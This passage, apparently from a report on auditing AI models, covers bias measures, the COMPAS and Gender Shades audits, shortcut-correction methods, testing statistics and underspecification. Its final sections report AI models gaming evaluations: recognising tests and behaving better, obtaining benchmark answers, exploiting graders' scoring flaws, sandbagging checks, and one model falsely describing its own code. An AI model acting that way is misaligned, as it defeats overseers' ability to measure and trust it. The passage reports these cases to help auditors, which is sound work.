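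Wang and colleagues also planted biases that a medical model might pick up by accident: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient is young, and choosing a low dose because the patient is Asian. An auditing agent investigated 163 models, each with one of these biases. It started from ten examples of biased answers, an advantage a real auditor would not have. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

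Without white-box tools, the agent tended to succeed more often when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). All three white-box tools helped to find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. If a model used a patient's age without ever mentioning it, the bias would therefore be much harder to find than the average over all 163 models suggests.

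## How is a model tested for bias, changed and tested again?

To test a model for bias, an auditor first chooses what to measure, then compares the model's results for different groups of people, such as men and women. The choice matters because a model can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another.

### Measures of bias and why they conflict

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. An auditor could compare any of these measures between groups:

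- The selection rate is the share of the group that the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share that the model flags among people who are not arrested again.
- The false negative rate is the share that the model fails to flag among people who are arrested again. Recall is 1 minus this rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are arrested again.
- Calibration concerns scores instead of flags. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be arrested again, whichever group they belong to.

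The table shows a model with the same precision and recall for two groups that have different base rates (the share of people in each group who are arrested again).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged, arrested again | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
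| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Among people who would not be arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more people in group B, until 160 of the 800 who are not arrested again were flagged. But even if the model then flagged all 200 who are arrested again, its precision in group B would be only 200/360, or 56%.

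Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision (PPV) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) cannot both be equal unless the model's flags are never wrong. Calibration leads to a similar conflict. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues showed that, when a score is calibrated, two groups generally cannot have both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not.

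Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as high risk and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company's statement that a score means "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race".

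Both sides' figures were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's analysis, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white ones. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but the gap in false positive rates remained at a higher one.

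### Which measure should decide

*Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that a group's rate depends on who is in the group. If 1,000 people of obviously low risk joined group A and the model flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 6.7%, even though the model would treat the existing members the same as before.

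However, equal precision does not protect people who would not have reoffended from harsher penalties. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a policy that gives one penalty to people with a high-risk score and a lighter one to everybody else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the false positive rates. If the penalties were 12 months and 2 months, people in group A who do not reoffend would serve 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 months longer on average than those in the other group.

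Which measure of bias is most defensible depends on what happens to the people a model flags. False positives matter most when a flag brings a penalty. False negatives may matter more when it brings help, as with a US federal score used to plan support and supervision after conviction. Selection rates suit hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar rates for different groups. New York City's audits of hiring software compare these rates. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so no formula can settle the choice of measure. The auditor should still choose it before testing, because otherwise the developer can report whichever measure makes the model look best.

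### One cycle of an audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a five-stage procedure for companies to audit their own models before release. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medicine and finance.

| Stage | The auditors' work | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State the intended use and who could be harmed | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
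| Mapping | Interview the people who built the system and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather documents about the data and the model | Checklist, data and model descriptions |
| Testing | Test the model, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

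The list of possible failures comes from an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors rank the failures by likelihood and severity, and update the ranking after the tests. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents needed to reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the worst outcome appears to be a dissatisfied customer. Mapping reveals that the booth could exclude some people, including autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common. The data description shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger.

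Suppose the auditors compare false negative rates across age groups and find that the booth misses 20% of older customers' smiles but 5% of younger customers'. The shortage of older faces is a possible cause, so the developer adds more of them and trains the model again. The auditors then test it on photographs of people who were not in the first test. If the rate for older customers falls to 6%, the shortage was probably the cause. If it stays at 20%, they have to look for another cause, such as wrong labels or a shortcut. They should record the failed correction too, so that nobody repeats it.

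An audit can also end in a decision not to release the model. Raji and colleagues' second example is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false positive may separate a family and a false negative may leave a child in danger. They conclude that the company might have to stop or cancel the project.

The procedure does not specify how close the groups' results must be for a model to pass. Raji and colleagues suggest that standards similar to the risk thresholds in safety engineering could be developed. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and say internal audits should be only one part of a wider system of checks.

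### The face-analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial programs that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. The audit came from outside the companies that made the programs. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing groups. For example, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government collection, were women with darker skin.

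Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the set.

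Buolamwini and Gebru compared skin type and gender in combination, because separate comparisons can hide the worst result. Suppose the four groups are the same size, and a program is wrong for 30% of darker-skinned women and for nobody else. Its error rate would be 15% for all women and 15% for all darker-skinned people, half the rate for darker-skinned women. In the programs they tested, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

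The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public version named them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The gap in the table is the highest error rate among the four groups minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
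|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months, and accuracy improved both overall and for the group with the worst results. This is good evidence that poor lighting or cameras did not make the gaps unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that publicity caused the improvement, because Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested in 2017, may have improved by just as much.

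The retest also used the same photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the test set with the companies, but anyone could rebuild it from the published description. They therefore could not rule out that the companies had tuned the new versions to these particular faces.

IBM's figures show why a retest should use the same rules as the original test. The company ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the independent retest found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. The original audit and the independent retest counted every answer, although they also left out faces that the software failed to detect.

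### From classifying gender to recognising people

An improvement on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. False positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Such an error could lead the police to the wrong person.

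Large differences still appear in official tests. In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that British police used to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men, so the combined figure for black people understated the rate for black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm without statistically significant bias and would begin trials in early 2026.

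### When the label carries the bias

The face audits compared the programs' answers with reliable labels. If the labels are biased, a model can pass a test for bias and still treat a group unfairly. This is a concern with COMPAS, because an arrest is an imperfect record of who has committed a crime.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Less money was spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave black patients lower scores.

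Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' number of chronic illnesses. A calibration test against the algorithm's own label, cost, would have shown little wrong, because black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, black patients' share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

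The researchers reduced this bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. Working with the developer, they tested a label that combined health with cost, and the excess of illness among black patients with the same score fell by 84%. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the bias, because the costs were recorded accurately.

### Correcting a model that uses a shortcut

When the cause is a shortcut, the developer can try to make the model stop using it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for doing this in image classifiers:

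- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the confounder's direction in the activations, as a concept activation vector does, and removes it. The layers after that point are then retrained.
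- RR-ClArC leaves the direction in place but adds a penalty to the loss when the output is sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data.

In CFKD, an image generator changes each image just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose the generator adds a hospital tag to a healthy patient's X-ray and the model's prediction changes to "sick". The teacher says the patient is still healthy, so the image is added to the training set with the label "healthy". The original data have few images of healthy patients with tags, and adding more weakens the link between tag and disease.

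The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 images for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, the confounder matched the label in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the asymmetric versions, only one group was rare. The confounders were the background brightness of simple drawings of squares, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling people, gender in a test for blonde hair, and the hospital's colouring of tissue samples. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural confounder, follicle size.

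The uncorrected models had learned these shortcuts thoroughly. On the symmetric squares, the model scored 97.5% in validation, but on a balanced test set it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group. The next table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the four groups when the researchers gave the methods the correct group labels, which CFKD does not need.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
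|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blonde hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blonde hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
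| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets and the second-best on two. Its average over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% for the uncorrected models. But on the asymmetric tissue images, it left the average unchanged and lowered the accuracy of the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because it takes a specialist to judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

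There are reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. Bender is also one of its inventors. The teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD a source of unbiased judgement that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it works best with images kept out of the original training, and none were available. The model had usually memorised the images used to correct it, which left little loss to learn from. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

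Even after the best corrections, the models often still performed poorly on one group. After CFKD, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on the symmetric squares but 45.9% on the symmetric tissue images and 52.1% on the symmetric blonde-hair set. A developer who reported only average accuracy could easily miss such poor performance on one group.

### Missing group labels and too few rare cases

Four of the five methods require labels showing which images contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, but got usable ones for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by hand. In one version of the smiling dataset, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

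Rare groups are hard to find with SpRAy because other oddities can stand out more. In the tissue images, it picked out a few samples with a black bar across them instead of the difference between hospitals. In the blonde-hair photographs, it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender. The black bars and background colours may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

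A correction based on wrong labels can make a model worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.8% with the correct labels, while the uncorrected model scored 72.5%.

Choosing between corrected versions was also unreliable. Most methods have settings that the developer adjusts by comparing validation scores, but here a rare group often had only two validation images. Suppose 20 versions each classify 30% of a rare group correctly. Each has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will, and so appear perfect on that group.

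Delzer and Bender saw the effects of this. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blonde-hair set, correcting the first layer scored best in validation, but correcting the sixth scored best on the test set. For RR-ClArC on the follicles with SpRAy's labels, picking a version by its validation score worked no better than picking one at random. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to adjust, so there were fewer chances to pick a version that scored well only by luck.

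CFKD avoids some of this by using the teacher's judgements to choose a version. Otherwise, the developer needs to collect more validation examples of the rare groups, which requires knowing what the confounder is.

### Reusing the test set

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses its results to decide what to change. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 images, and every version has a true accuracy of 95%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 96.7% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

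Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015), using simulated data with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. When an analyst leaked information by using the held-out set to help select variables, the resulting classifier scored about 63% on that set.

One solution is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The program allows a limited number of such differences, after which the analyst needs new held-out data.

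A simpler precaution is to set aside a second test set and use it only once, on the final version of the model. For a bias audit, this set needs enough people from each group, including rare groups. The face audits would have given stronger evidence of improvement if the retest had included new people alongside the original 1,270.

### Looking for new faults after a correction

A correction can also make a model worse at something the original test did not cover. Group DRO, for example, helped the rare groups in the symmetric squares but introduced some new mistakes on the common groups. An auditor can find such losses in an image classifier with labelled groups by comparing results for every group before and after the correction, but a language model can change in far more ways than anyone could list in advance.

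Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method that searches for these changes:

1. Sort a large set of prompts by topic, and have the original and changed models answer them.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
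3. Give a second language model this description and a series of new answers, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Keep the description if the scores distinguish the two models better than chance. A correction for the number of tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.
5. Have a language model summarise the themes that recur in the remaining descriptions.

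To check that the method works, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities and compared it with the same model without the instruction, four times for each personality. The method identified the personality from at least one unrelated topic in every run, and from 65% of unrelated topics on average. The test was fairly easy because the instruction was present in every conversation. The descriptions distinguished the models with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with averages between 0.58 and 0.74 for the real changes below.

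The researchers then examined three real changes. In the first, they trained a model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. In the second, they edited ten facts directly in a model's parameters, and in the third, they tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test for three sets of prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Prompts about people and social groups (of 50) | Questions about common misconceptions (of 15) |
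|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing ten facts should have had a narrow effect, but the edited model's longer answers often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of the drift. In these answers, the model also described entertainers as political figures and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Yet a standard test with yes-or-no questions showed almost no change in its personality.

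The model that had forgotten Harry Potter showed no detectable change in personality or values. But it more often left blanks or gave wrong facts when completing sentences about real people, a mild effect that an auditor using only the personality prompts would have missed.

A developer could use the same method to compare a model before and after a correction for bias, although none of the three changes was such a correction. The search costs about nine cents per description, which is cheap enough to repeat after each change. Its findings still need checking, because a description can distinguish two models even if parts of it are wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method examines typical answers, so it may miss a fault that appears only rarely or only when a user deliberately provokes it.

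## How much testing is enough, and what can no test show?

A search for rare faults can find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditor stopped too soon. The number of tests needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls.

### What a run without failures proves

If a model fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it passes all of them. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

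(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A few failures raise the bound.

| Tests | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 per million | 4.7 per million | 6.3 per million |
| 3,000,000 | 1.0 per million | 1.6 per million | 2.1 per million |

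Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. Even at that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would fail about ten times a day.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

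The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose an auditor writes 100 questions for a language model and has software reword each one in 30 ways. If failures on versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment used earlier for surgical videos divides the number of tests by 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 tests count as about 194 independent ones. The bound is then about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

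The tests must also be a fair sample of the stated use. The tag reader from the first section would pass any number of tests on sick patients with tags and healthy patients without them. The bound also does not apply to a user who deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail.

Finally, a test only counts the failures that somebody notices. In February 2026, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Another Claude model graded 1,000 random transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. For this sample, which mixed several versions of the model, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% of transcripts. If the grader would detect only half of all cases, the bound doubles to 0.6%. There is no bound for kinds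 of sandbagging that the grader cannot detect, and Anthropic thinks a sufficiently subtle kind could easily have escaped notice.

### Small groups

A bias audit needs enough people in every group. The 95% margin of error for a group's accuracy is about 1.96 times its standard error. At 90% accuracy, that is 5.9 percentage points for a group of 100 people and 1.9 points for a group of 1,000.

Comparing two groups takes more people, because both figures are uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is 8.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 85%, the auditor needs about 680 people in each group.

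Very large differences can be detected with smaller samples. The *Gender Shades* test set had about 271 women with darker skin, so the worst error rate for them, 34.7%, had a margin of error of roughly 5.7 points. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap of more than 30 points between that rate and the rate for lighter-skinned men.

Some measures use only part of a group. If 5% of patients are sick, a group of 1,000 has about 50 sick patients, and only those 50 determine the false negative rate. The margin of error for a recall of 90% is then 8.3 points. Dividing patients by several characteristics at once makes the groups even smaller. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three hospitals make 120 combinations, so a test set of 12,000 patients has an average of only 100 in each.

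The margin formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model is right about all 100 people in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true error rate could be as high as 3% under the earlier bound.

### Many comparisons

An auditor who checks many groups will find some differences by chance. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where no difference exists. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

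The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 20 tests then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

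The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits something else, the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports everything up to that position. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.)

Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm report only the first difference. Benjamini–Hochberg reports the first three, because its limits for the first four positions are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01.

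Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real faults easier to miss. With Bonferroni's stricter level, detecting the difference between 90% and 85% takes about 1,300 people in each group instead of 680. An auditor screening for problems can therefore accept more false alarms and test each suspicious group again on new people. Of 20 comparisons with no real difference, an average of one would raise a false alarm in the first test, and only 0.05 would raise one in both tests. A developer who chooses the best of many models on one test set faces a similar problem, which the previous section described.

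The auditor also has to correct for the number of groups when no tests fail. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit in all 20 groups, the auditor has to replace 3/n with about 6/n, which doubles the number of tests needed in each group.

### Models that match on the test set and differ elsewhere

More tests of the same kind cannot help a developer choose between models that pass them all. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, can affect which of these models the developer gets.

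D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about ten points apart. Sampling error would be below 0.2 points for the 50,000 photographs, which is too small to explain that spread. The researchers also trained models to detect eye disease, and these differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

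The contrast can be far greater in text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A developer who trained one copy and looked only at its ordinary score could have ended up with a copy at either extreme.

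In a newer, less dramatic result, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT in 2026 to reduce its shortcuts, and its score on a related test still varied by about four points over three runs. Barez and colleagues treat the problem as a basic limit of testing by behaviour, because two models can give the same outputs while one relies on a shortcut. This difference matters to a user only because a test covers some of the possible inputs, and the models may give different outputs on the rest.

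A qualification applies only to a particular set of parameters. Retraining with the same data and settings produces a different model, so the auditor has to repeat at least the stress tests. The developer can train several copies and keep the one that does best on these tests, but this protects only against the stresses that somebody thought to test.

### What attribution cannot establish

When two models tie on every test, feature attribution methods can fail to distinguish them by the features they use. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, a large family that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs. It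 is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

The theorems also assume that the model comes from a family flexible enough to change its behaviour near one input without changing it elsewhere, as neural networks are. Suppose the auditor has only the attribution scores and wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. For any rule the auditor uses, the sensitivity (how reliably it gives yes when the answer is yes) and the specificity (how reliably it gives no when the answer is no) add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss.

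An example with one input shows why. The input is the brightness of a hospital tag, from 0 to 1, and the baseline is 0. The output changes linearly between the values shown, and the tag in the image being explained has a brightness of 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution to the tag | Effect of fading the tag from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
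| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output for 1 minus its output for 0, regardless of its outputs in between. Models A and B therefore get the same score, although they respond to fading in opposite ways. Models C and D both get a score of zero, although only D ignores the tag.

The theorems are about the worst case and do not show how often trained networks behave like B or C. They do not apply to simple families such as linear models, where the sign of the attribution, together with the baseline, does give the direction of the effect. Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, model A would get +0.1 and model B −0.2, which correctly separates them. The theorems do not cover plain gradients, because these are not complete, but Adebayo and colleagues found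 that gradient heatmaps highlighted tags that sound models did not use.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the auditor wants to know, then running the model on inputs that test it. One extra run at a brightness of 0.5 is enough to distinguish all four models.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. The cars' software detected when an official test was under way and cut emissions during it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

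Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test can directly spoil the measurement. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6, while being tested on finding obscure information on the web, worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

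A model can recognise a test and still give trustworthy results, as cheema points out, if it behaves the same when it does not recognise one. An auditor therefore needs to know how much recognition changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure this by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and repeating its tests.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried four versions of this intervention. One caused a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, and the others had much smaller effects. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rate of Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, bad behaviour stayed near zero. However, when Anthropic checked the blackmail test, signs that the model recognised the test without saying so had fallen substantially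 but were still fairly common, so the experiment did not show how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

Three months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 with 200 test scenarios. All three interventions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, including deception, cooperation with misuse and leaving out important information. Rates of power-seeking and self-preservation remained low. The most common pattern in the worst-affected scenarios was that the model identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it or left it out of its answer.

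The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The unrelated interventions that Anthropic used as controls also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less. All the interventions also made the model's output worse in general, which alone could cause it to omit a warning. Anthropic tentatively concludes that recognising a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. If so, the scores from Anthropic's ordinary tests are slightly too favourable.

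More realistic tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. Anthropic measured internal signs that the model recognized a test, both in real coding sessions and in simulated sessions based on them. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored at or below the median real session. The figure would have been about 50% if the model's activations had not distinguished simulated sessions from real ones.

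The system card for Opus 4.8 also has evidence of the model reasoning about how a grader will score its work, which is a related problem. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's activations showed signs of this even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, a classifier judged that the model was adapting its work to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not consider these rates precise, and they are averages over training that may not describe the released model. They are still a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone.

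*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the added line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, covers one added line in one task.

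Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other test tasks either. But it exploited scoring flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. In some runs it also described its own code falsely, and so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader's correct flags were errors. An auditor who used only obvious traps would have judged this model more honest than it was.

cheema's critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is about this missing measurement. The share of audit transcripts in which recognition appeared to shape a choice, 43% as mentioned earlier, was up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Without knowing whether recognition made those choices better or worse, and by how much, a reader cannot correct the other results in the card. cheema also finds the card's wording unclear about how common recognition was.

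A model can also mistake reality for a test, as one Claude model did in the break-ins described earlier, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. After disclosing incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

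### What auditors lose without access to the model

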